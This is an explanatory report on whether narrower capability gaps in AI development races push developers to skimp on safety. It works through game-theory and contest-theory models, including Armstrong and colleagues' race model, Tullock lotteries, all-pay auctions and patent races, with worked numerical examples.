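# Do closer AI races make developers cut more safety corners?

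## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to build a powerful AI system before their rivals do. Each competitor also decides how careful to be, including how long to test a system before releasing it, how many computer chips to devote to safety research, and whether to withhold a system after a bad test. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, and many of these models bear on whether a developer cuts more safety corners when its nearest rival is close.

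The best-known answer is yes. Suppose a full round of safety tests takes three months. A developer with a year's lead can run the tests and still release first, but one with two weeks' lead has to choose between testing and winning. Its rival faces nearly the same choice, since skipping the tests would put it in front. When the two are almost equal, skipping a little safety work can decide who wins, so both are tempted to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this argument the mathematical form that later modellers keep returning to.

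The opposite intuition is equally natural. A developer that is behind and plays safe will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by gambling. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares the situation to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if an official is likely to catch them. A runner far behind gives up. The runner most likely to cheat is only some way back and knows that a short cut is the only way left to win. If AI races work like that, the race might become safer when the developer behind catches up.

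In a running race, though, a referee disqualifies the cheat and leaves the other runners alone. In an AI race, the deterrent is the chance of a disaster, which would also harm the honest racers. So the analogy can't settle the question, and neither can the three-month example. Both leave out how badly each racer wants to stop the other, how surely a lead turns into a win, and what each knows about the other's position.

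### The basic terms

The *leader* is the racer ahead and the *laggard* is the racer behind. In a *tie*, neither is ahead. The *capability gap* (Δ) is the leader's capability lead over its nearest rival, and a race is close, or level, when Δ is small. A racer's *safety level* (s) runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). In the simplest models, s is also the chance that the winner's system causes no disaster. *Disaster risk* is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe that harms all the racers.

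The *safety-performance trade-off* is the assumption that more safety means less speed or less capability. Without this trade-off, a race would give developers no reason to skip precautions. It can take several forms. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan starts from hardware. A laboratory can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, but each chip can do only one of these at a time. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes the most ordinary case, in which a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

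*Enmity* (e) is how much a racer loses if a rival succeeds safely. At e = 0, the racer does not care who wins. At e = 1, the rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up with the United States, while Russia might well do so. Between companies, enmity would largely be the business a firm loses when another gets there first.

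A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no racer can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two equally capable developers each decide whether to run their safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it is certain to win. An untested system has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, while a tested system never causes one. A developer gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity is at its maximum, so it also gets 0 if its rival wins. The table shows a developer's average payoff.

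| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer skips | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If both developers test, either could raise its expected value from 0.5 to 0.8 by skipping, so both testing is not an equilibrium. Both skipping is an equilibrium, because each expects 0.4 and would get nothing if it alone switched to testing. Each would do better if both tested. If one developer instead has a lead so large that it wins whatever either of them does, it expects 1 if it tests and 0.8 if it skips, so it tests. This example illustrates the claim that closer races make developers cut more safety corners.

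Real developers don't have to work all this out in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reach an equilibrium gradually, with each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other's last cut.

The example has one very artificial feature, which is that a developer that skips alone always wins. In practice the better performer sometimes loses, because a training run fails or a rival has a lucky idea. Modellers handle luck with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts or performance into chances of winning. For two racers with performance q₁ and q₂, a common version gives the first racer's chance as

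p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(q₁ − q₂))),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how surely the better performer wins. Let the first racer be ahead by 0.1. With m = 1 its chance is about 52 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. With m = 10 it is 73 percent, and with m = 100 the first racer is practically certain to win. The lead has not changed in any of these cases. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the word "decisive" in this sense, for races in which small leads in performance bring larger probabilities of victory.

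### Five things that "more competition" can mean

People often ask more loosely whether competition makes AI less safe. Economists have had trouble with a similarly loose question, whether competition leads firms to do more research. Schmutzler (2010), in *Is Competition Good for Innovation?*, surveyed a large literature on that question. He found no consensus even on the direction of the effect, and spent much of the survey on sources of confusion in the theory. "More competition" in AI can mean at least five different changes, and the answer can differ for each.

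The gap may shrink while everything else stays the same, as when a laggard goes from a year behind to a month behind. The claim about close races is about this change.

If a capable third developer enters the race, it may land close to the leader, so the number of developers rises as the gap shrinks. The source of the new developer's resources also matters. An entrant that brings its own chips and staff adds to the total effort, whereas splitting one large company into two, called *fragmentation*, divides the same resources among more developers.

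The prize can grow while the racers' positions stay the same. If the market for AI doubles, for example, every racer has more to win. In the standard contest model, each racer multiplies the value of the prize by its chance of winning and weighs the result against the cost of its effort. The prize and the chance of winning are separate terms in this calculation, but people who talk about "the stakes" tend not to distinguish between them.

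The contest may become more decisive. Suppose customers used to choose an AI system partly from habit and partly on price, but now all switch to whichever model tops the rankings. A slight edge that used to win a slightly larger share of the market now wins nearly all of it, even though the gap between developers is the same size as before.

Finally, racers may learn more about one another. A leader that does not know it has a long lead cannot relax. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the study by Emery-Xu and colleagues, illustrates this with the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and pressed for a delay to allow more calculations and tests. The project team showed that this was improbable, but some worry lasted until after the first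 test explosion in 1945. The work went ahead anyway, partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb and acted on the gap it imagined.

Recent models separate at least some of these factors. Gan varies the prize, the contest's sensitivity to a lead and the number of laboratories separately. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) distinguishes the size of the market from each firm's resources. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Outside the models, several factors can change together. When a lagging developer releases a strong new system and publishes its test scores, it both narrows the gap and reveals it, and it may attract investors who enlarge the prize. If the leader then cuts its testing short, observers will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

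### What a formal model can show

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. From the numbers in the table above, it follows that both developers skip their tests, but those numbers are invented. If the chance that an untested system causes a disaster is three in five instead of one in five, skipping alone yields 0.4, less than the 0.5 from testing together, so both testing becomes an equilibrium. The same is true if the risk stays at one in five and enmity falls from 1 to 0.2. Both skipping also remains an equilibrium in each case, and the model does not determine which of the two the developers would reach. The gap is zero throughout, so two equal rivals can be reckless or careful depending on the risk of disaster and their enmity, which no one has measured for AI.

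Much larger models have the same limit, since even their precise figures apply only to the scenario being modelled. Gan traces a race month by month as computing power grows and safety knowledge accumulates, and warns that the baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe.

Some assumptions affect the models' results more than the modelers may have intended. Emery and colleagues trace one finding of the Armstrong model to the assumptions that the better performer always wins, however small its edge, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The first assumption amounts to an infinite m in the notation above. Armstrong and colleagues list several things they left out, including enmity that differs between pairs of rivals and imprecise information about capabilities. Many of the models also end when someone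 wins, but the AI company Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.

The models are still useful. When two of them give different results for close races, a reader can look for the assumption behind the difference and ask whether it holds for AI developers. This is seldom possible with verbal arguments, because the people making them usually have not said how decisive the contest is or how much the rivals dislike each other.

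### Why the answer matters

Arguments for keeping AI methods secret rest partly on the claim that closer races make developers cut more safety corners. The reasoning is that if developers publish how they build and train their systems, rivals catch up and the leader loses the spare time it needed for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of safety work that takes six months after the rest of a system is finished. A leader in a tight race could do that work only by giving up its lead. *Openness about methods*, such as publishing a training recipe, can change the gap between developers, while openness about capabilities, such as publishing a test score, changes what rivals know about that gap.

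AI companies also make this argument. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race with Chinese laboratories would push firms in both countries to release models faster and without prudent safety measures. It says the gap is narrow partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The warning is a judgement, and Anthropic does not measure how firms' conduct changes as a gap narrows. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it wants to hold back.

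If developers are more careless when they are nearly level, then secrecy, controls on chip exports and anything else that lengthens the lead may improve safety. But if the greater danger is a capable developer that has fallen behind and has little to lose, the same measures could put a developer in that position.

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, which means advancing capability no faster than safety knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. A long-standing obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. *Labs are begging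 for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. The gap between the leading firm and the one behind it affects both how much the leader can slow down and how the follower would respond.

The report first covers models of AI races and the older economic models of contests and innovation races that they borrow from. It then covers experiments, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Data from races outside AI follow. The report ends with the conduct of the AI companies themselves, where the evidence is most direct and the five changes are hardest to separate.

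## The model in which a narrow lead means little safety

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their model at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The model is very small, and the part about close races takes half a page of school algebra.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes as how quickly the team could develop the AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level s, and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there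 is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Because the model subtracts precautions directly from a developer's score, capability and safety are on the same scale. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a developer would lose from its score by taking full precautions. If full precautions took three months, that lead would be about eighteen days.

### How the laggard limits the leader

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. (Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that cannot see the gap, which gives different results.) The leader has chosen some safety level s. The laggard starts Δ behind, so it can get the higher score only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. If it does, it wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is therefore what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

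s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, because a winner's expected payoff is simply its safety level. The highest level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard can beat a leader that takes full precautions by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Winning is then worth about 0.8 to the laggard and losing is worth 0.5, so it would overtake. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.7, the laggard would still overtake, because winning is worth about 0.5 and losing 0.35. Overtaking stops benefiting the laggard only when the leader's safety is down to 0.4. The laggard would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is worth 0.2. The leader can stop cutting safety at that point, where the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

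In this equilibrium the leader always wins, and only the leader's AI can cause a disaster. Even so, the leader's safety depends on what the laggard could do. Similarly, a shop might keep its prices low to stop a competitor from opening across the street, so the competitor affects the shop's prices without ever opening.

The threat has to be real, or the leader could ignore it. Emery-Xu and colleagues work out the laggard's safety level by taking a version of the model that includes luck and reducing the luck to zero. The result is (1 − e)Δ/e, exactly Δ below the leader's level, so the two scores are equal and the leader just wins. Any extra precaution would make the leader lose. In the example, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. At maximum enmity, the laggard takes no precautions, and the leader's safety level can be no higher than the size of its lead.

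Teams further back don't affect the leader's choice. If the leader's safety level is 0.4, a team 0.3 behind would have to drop its own below 0.1 to win, but it can get 0.2 by letting the leader win. The formula therefore contains only the gap to the nearest rival. Extra teams matter in this version of the model because they make a close rival more likely.

The two front runners would each do better if both took full precautions. In the example, the leader would expect 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. If they agreed to do so, however, the laggard could get almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a possibility for teams that have already learned to coordinate, but the model includes no way to enforce them.

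### What enmity does

The table applies the formula to several gaps and three levels of enmity. The figures are the probability that the race ends in disaster.

| Capability gap (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A leader takes full precautions once its lead is at least e, the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, it needs a lead as large as everything it gives up by being fully safe, and at e = 0.1 a tenth of that is enough. As enmity approaches 0, the range of leads small enough to make the leader cut precautions shrinks to nothing. At e = 0, the laggard never tries to overtake, because it would get s by losing and less than s by winning.

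The averages show the same pattern. Suppose two teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives a disaster risk, averaged over all possible gaps, of 67 percent at e = 1, 42 percent at e = 0.5 and about 10 percent at e = 0.1.

The top row of the table seems wrong, because two teams that hardly mind losing to each other accept certain disaster. They do so for the same reason that the two equal developers skipped their tests, except that here each team can cut its safety in tiny steps. A tiny cut barely raises the risk of disaster and guarantees a win, so each team undercuts the other until no safety is left, however low the enmity. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds much the same in a model where no rival has a head start. If the stronger technology is almost sure to win, all the developers drop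 their restrictions, even when winning is worth very little to them compared with avoiding a catastrophe. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model with an enmity of 0.01, a lead of only 0.01 restores full safety. It is hard to believe that such a small lead would make so much difference in a real race.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name for e, because the number also depends on how bad a disaster would be. A team could hate losing and still have a low e if it thought a disaster would kill everyone.

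In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They give disaster a cost C, relative to the value of a safe win, and let C exceed 1. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, who set the value of a disaster at 0. But shifting and rescaling all the payoffs together changes nobody's choices. If the loser of a safe race gets nothing, a disaster cost of C is equivalent to an enmity of 1/(1 + C) in the older model, so a cost of 9 is an enmity of 0.1. The older model therefore already covers developers who greatly fear a disaster, and it predicts that they need only a small lead to be fully safe. For closeness to have a strong effect, developers must find losing nearly as bad as a disaster, or at least act as if they did.

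Developers could lower enmity deliberately by adopting a *windfall clause*, which Bova and colleagues study. It is a promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose again that the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, but that both firms pledge half of the prize and each values donated money at 60 percent of money it keeps. A safe win is then worth 0.8 to the winner, and the loser gets 0.55 instead of 0.5. Relative to the smaller prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Even after giving away half its prize, the leader expects about 0.51 instead of 0.4, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

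The clause has no effect if firms place no value on donated money. It also depends on the winner keeping its word, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology may make rivals friendlier, but it probably also helps the laggard catch up. Because safety depends on the gap divided by enmity, sharing helps only when enmity falls by a larger proportion than the gap. If sharing halves both, the leader is exactly as careful as before. If it shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 and lowers enmity only from 0.5 to 0.4, disaster risk rises from 60 percent to about 88 percent.

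A merger between the two front runners avoids this problem, at least if the joint project is as capable as the old leader, because the next rival is further back. A merger of two laggards could have the opposite effect by bringing them closer to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues don't model how capabilities combine, so the suggestion to merge is based on how merging affects enmity and the number of teams.

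Sharing also has a different effect when it is complete. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead by hurrying, and all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a tied team can still get ahead by dropping a precaution.

### The assumptions behind the formula

In the abstract of the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues say the practical lessons apply if the results persist in more realistic models. Besides known capabilities, the formula s = Δ/e requires six assumptions: there is one winner, luck plays no part, each team moves once, capabilities are fixed, only the winner's safety counts, and safety reduces speed one for one. Later modellers have dropped each of these six, in different combinations.

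The derivation depends most on the assumption that luck plays no role. Without luck, the laggard can calculate exactly how much safety to give up, and the leader can calculate exactly where to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and replace it with a contest success function, as do Gan, Polborn, and Roussel and colleagues.

With this change, a wider lead still makes the leader much more willing to be careful in Roussel and colleagues' model. A state that races and wins there runs a 15 percent risk of disaster, while a state that pauses runs none. If the loser gets nothing and luck plays a modest part (equivalent to a decisiveness of 10), their formulas imply that a state level with a racing rival will pause only if it thinks a disaster is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold falls to about 1.4 times for a state with a lead of 0.2, and rises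 to about sixteen times for a state that far behind. A reckless laggard does no direct harm in the Armstrong model because it never wins, but when luck plays a part it sometimes wins and can cause a disaster.

The laggard's recklessness would also matter if its own system could cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues rule this out by arguing that if a team with few precautions causes a disaster first, it has "won" the race. That argument makes less sense if the race doesn't end with the first AI and the losers keep building. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their own model.

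In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a competing product instead of one winning the race, and the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. With a gap of 0.2 at maximum enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0, so weighting them equally would raise disaster risk from 80 to 90 percent even if neither team changed its behaviour. Their behaviour would also change for the worse, because a team's own precautions would provide only half as much protection but slow it down just as much. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous as the loser's safety counts for more.

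The idea of a single winner has another weakness. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 online discussion of the model, one contributor pointed out that technology companies were already competing to have the best AI of the moment, though no one had built a superintelligence. Such a company earns something from being ahead at every stage. It also has customers and a reputation to lose, which the model leaves out.

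Another objection in the same discussion is that each team in the model sets its precautions only once, so it cannot start carelessly and slow down later, or wait to see what its rival does. A laboratory's effort on safety may change radically over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe their current work is dangerous. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams instead choose between safe and unsafe development in every round of a long race, and a team that others catch developing unsafely can lose that round's earnings.

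Stafford and colleagues also drop the assumption that capabilities are fixed. Their racers gain knowledge during the race, so one that is behind can wait and hope to catch up instead of gambling immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and both keep earning profits until a disaster ends the game. Each firm can therefore make its restraint depend on the other's. A model with a single move rules this out, which partly explains why it predicts little safety in close races.

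The assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit is partly a choice of units, but it determines how much safety a given lead allows. If a unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the same lead would allow twice as much safety, up to full safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replace both this trade-off and the fixed capabilities with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. Each firm then chooses its speed as well as its precautions, rather than entering the race with a head start.

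## Contest theory: why evenly matched rivals try hardest

The claim that close AI races reduce safety resembles an older claim in economics, that people compete hardest against rivals of about their own strength. Economists study this with models of contests, in which more effort brings a better chance of a prize, but contestants can't recover their effort whether they win or lose. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists lawsuits, job promotions, research, elections, wars and sport as examples of contests.

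### The lottery contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modelled lobbying as a kind of lottery. In the simplest version, each unit of effort buys a ticket and one ticket wins. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 1, and the first is better at turning effort into results, so that a unit of its effort buys a tickets instead of one. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first wins with probability

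p = ax / (ax + y).

The first laboratory expects to gain p − x. It goes on spending until one more unit of effort would add exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when

ay / (ax + y)² = 1.

The same reasoning for the second laboratory gives ax / (ax + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, and then

x = y = a / (1 + a)².

| Advantage (a) | Each spends | Stronger wins | Stronger expects to gain | Weaker expects to gain |
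|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Economists call this fall in spending the *discouragement effect*. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) summarises the usual explanation, which is that the weaker contestant tries less because it has little chance of winning, and this lets the stronger one ease off too. The formula gives a more exact reason. Each laboratory spends p(1 − p), its chance of winning times its chance of losing, which is largest when both chances are a half. If one laboratory is 90 percent sure to win, neither can change the outcome much by working a little harder.

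The *tournament* model that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981 is closer to an AI race, because a contestant can have a head start. Each contestant's output is its effort plus a random amount of luck, and the highest output wins. A little extra effort changes the winner only if the finish would otherwise be very close. If large differences in luck are rarer than small ones, a long head start makes close finishes rare, so both contestants put in less effort.

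Tullock's contest is mathematically a tournament with one particular distribution of luck, as Drugov and Ryvkin point out. The same distribution produces the contest success function common in AI race models. In that function, an extra 0.01 of performance raises a racer's chance of winning, p, by about 0.01 × m × p(1 − p), where m is the contest's decisiveness. If m is 10, the gain is 2.5 percentage points for a racer level with its rival, about 1 point for a racer ahead by 0.2, and less than a tenth of a point for one ahead by 0.5. So the temptation to drop a precaution for a little more performance is also strongest when the two are level.

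### When the highest effort always wins

In an *all-pay auction*, the contestant that makes the most effort is certain to win. The stronger contestant values the prize at v₁ and the weaker at v₂. These values can also represent differences in ability, because a contestant that finds effort half as burdensome behaves like one that values the prize twice as much.

Neither contestant can settle on a fixed amount of effort. If one always spent 0.3, the other would spend 0.31, the first would go to 0.32, and so on until one of them gave up. The other could then cut its spending to almost nothing, which would bring the first back in. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that the stronger contestant spends anything from 0 to v₂ with equal likelihood, or v₂/2 on average. The weaker one stays out with probability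 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise does the same. Their expected total effort is

(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁).

If both rivals value the prize at 1, their combined spending averages 1, and neither expects to gain anything. If the weaker one values it at only 0.5, it spends nothing half the time, and average combined spending falls to 0.375. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, tied rivals also destroy the whole value of the prize, by dropping their precautions.

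The lottery and the all-pay auction are two cases of a more general contest, in which contestants exert efforts x and y and the first wins with probability xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ). The exponent m, the contest's decisiveness, is 1 in the lottery and infinite in the all-pay auction. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) works out which value of m draws the most effort. The table applies these formulas to a stronger contestant that values the prize at 1.

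| Weaker contestant's value | Total effort, lottery | Total effort, all-pay auction | Decisiveness that draws most effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2 or more |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.156 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.67 |

Halving the prize's value to the weaker contestant reduces total effort by a third in the lottery and by almost two thirds in the all-pay auction. Equality therefore matters more when the contest is more decisive. Equal rivals put in twice as much effort in the all-pay auction as in the lottery, but very unequal rivals put in less, because the weaker one usually gives up. If the AI market became more decisive, two evenly matched developers would probably work much harder, and a developer far ahead of its only rival might relax.

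### Exceptions to the rule

Drugov and Ryvkin argue that the discouragement effect has no robust basis in theory, at least for contests with a single round. One of their reasons is that a gap can open in different ways. In the lottery, two contestants that each value the prize at 1 spend 0.5 between them. If the values change to 1.5 and 0.5, the total falls to 0.375. If they change to 2 and 1, the average value grows along with the gap, and the total rises to about 0.67. The stronger contestant spends 0.44 instead of 0.25, and the weaker one spends only slightly less than before. Likewise, an AI developer that pulls ahead because it has more to win may work harder than it did when it was level with its rival.

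In another of their examples, the prize stays the same. The stronger contestant's advantage multiplies the effect of its own effort and divides the effect of its rival's, and each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. As this advantage grows, the stronger contestant increases its effort by more than the weaker one reduces its own. Their formula implies that an advantage of 1.4 raises total effort by about 6 percent, as long as the weaker contestant doesn't drop out.

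These examples show that the rule can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) finds discouragement effects throughout a large family of contests that involve luck, including the usual tournament and versions of Tullock's contest. Experimental support is mixed. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) found that people tried less against a stronger opponent but no less against a weaker one.

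The rule also changes when there are more than two contestants. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) considers an organiser who can maximise total effort by giving extra weight to weaker contestants' efforts. The organiser should make two contestants exactly equal, but with three or more of unequal ability it should only reduce the inequality, because favouring the weak also weakens the incentives of the strong, who find effort easier.

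Suppose three contestants compete for a prize of 1, and their costs per unit of effort are 1, 2 and 3. Without weights on their efforts, the third stays out and total effort is 0.333. Weights that make all three equally competitive raise the total to 0.407, close to the maximum of 0.417. The weights that reach this maximum leave the weakest contestant with an effective cost of effort about 29 percent higher than the strongest's. With seven contestants whose costs run from 1 to 7, the weights that maximize total effort leave three of them out.

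Evenly matched contestants may work harder if the organiser favours one of them. Drugov and Ryvkin (2017), in *Biased contests for symmetric players*, show that favouring one contestant can be the best design for several of the goals an organiser might have. Most of this theory is about total effort, but Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, review models in which an organiser who cares about the highest single effort prefers some inequality. In the simplest AI race models, only the winner's precautions count, so a result about total effort could be misleading even if safety behaved just like effort.

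### Why the contestant behind gambles

Contestants can often choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. A laboratory that is behind might risk its next training run on an untried method. Suppose it trails the leader by one unit of performance, and the difference in luck between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its chance of winning is 16 percent. If the untried method doubles the standard deviation and leaves average performance unchanged, its chance rises to 31 percent. Even if the method also lowered its average performance by half a unit, it would still have a 23 percent chance.

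The leader prefers a method with predictable results, because any chance of winning that the laggard gains by gambling is lost by the leader. In a tie, the spread of results makes no difference, because each side has a 50 percent chance with either method. Gambling raises the chance of a laggard three units behind only from about 0.1 to 7 percent, a smaller gain than for a laggard one unit behind. Gambling is therefore most appealing at a moderate gap, whereas the incentive to work hard in the standard tournament is greatest in a tie.

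Gambling can also affect how hard the leader works. If the leader's performance is 0.5 higher and the laggard's gamble lowers decisiveness from 10 to 4, an extra 0.01 of performance becomes about six times as valuable to the leader, which gives it more reason to keep working hard. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) study contestants that choose both effort and risk in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. They find that giving the whole prize to the top performer draws the most effort in such contests, however steeply the burden of effort rises.

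In these models, "risk" means uncertainty about a contestant's own performance. A training run that may fail is risky in this sense, even if the failure would hurt only the laboratory that ran it. Skipping safety tests could endanger everyone else without being risky in this sense, if it reliably speeds up development. The theory predicts that a laggard will be careless about safety only if carelessness makes its performance less predictable, as when it deploys a method that nobody yet understands.

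### Why effort is different from safety

In the usual contest model, each contestant bears the full burden of its own effort, win or lose, and hurts rivals only by lowering their chances of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting precautions can harm a racer only if it wins, because the winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself.

Adding luck changes how the two racers respond to a capability gap. With Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs at maximum enmity and a decisiveness of 10, the leader's best safety level is 1/(10(1 − p)) and the laggard's is 1/(10p), where p is the leader's chance of winning. When the racers are equally capable, both choose 0.2, and the disaster risk is 80 percent. With a capability gap of about 0.51, the leader wins 80 percent of the time. Its safety level rises to 0.5, while the laggard's falls to 0.125.

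In the lottery contest, both sides reduced their effort equally as the gap grew. In this model, a wider gap makes the leader more careful and the laggard less careful, because a racer that is likely to win has more to fear from its own carelessness. The disaster risk still falls, to about 58 percent, because the more careful racer usually wins.

Enmity also affects whether equal rivals cut precautions. In the lottery, a smaller prize makes everyone spend less, but equal rivals still spend more than unequal ones. Safety can follow a different pattern. With the same amount of luck and an enmity of 0.2 or less, two equal racers both take full precautions. Dropping a precaution would improve a racer's chance of winning, but winning is only slightly better than losing to a safe rival, so the added risk of disaster outweighs the gain. Being level can therefore maximize rivals' effort without making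 them less safe. Without luck, tied racers would still drop every precaution.

Extra effort also does not have to reduce safety. A laboratory with a close rival may hire more engineers or raise money for more chips while keeping the same test schedule. Whether it cuts tests depends on what other ways it has to get ahead and how difficult or expensive they are.

The contest literature mostly treats effort as desirable. Chowdhury and colleagues discuss policies that make contests more equal, such as handicaps in golf and horse racing, and generally assume that the organiser wants as much effort as possible. They call this aim highly questionable when effort is linked to corruption, waste or the harmful use of resources. If effort in an AI race mainly means rushing, a gap between rivals is better than an even match, because evenly matched rivals would rush more.

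Some contest models do include effects on rivals. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2007) let each contestant's choice directly affect the other's payoff, by an amount that depends on who wins. Their solution is for two contestants in identical positions, so it can describe a level race but not how behaviour changes when one contestant gets ahead.

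## Innovation races: level firms, leaders and followers

In a one-off contest, each side chooses its effort once and then learns who won. Developing a technology usually takes many steps, and after each step the firms can see who is ahead and change their plans. Completing a step brings a firm closer to the prize and may also lead its rival to slow down or give up. Economists have studied such races mostly with patents in mind. They often look for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current position (a lead of one step with three to go, for example) and the choices form a Nash equilibrium from every position.

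### When a small lead ends the race

In some early models of patent races, a tiny lead can end the race at once. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when this happens. In its first model, two firms want the same patent, and a firm with more experience is more likely to make the discovery on any given day. The research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay until the end. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately, even though its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's.

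The follower has no reason to spend anything early in the race, because both firms can foresee that it would later have to leave. Both firms lose money at first, and neither can expect a profit against a determined rival until it has built up enough experience. The leader reaches that point first and will not quit afterwards, while the follower would still be expecting a loss.

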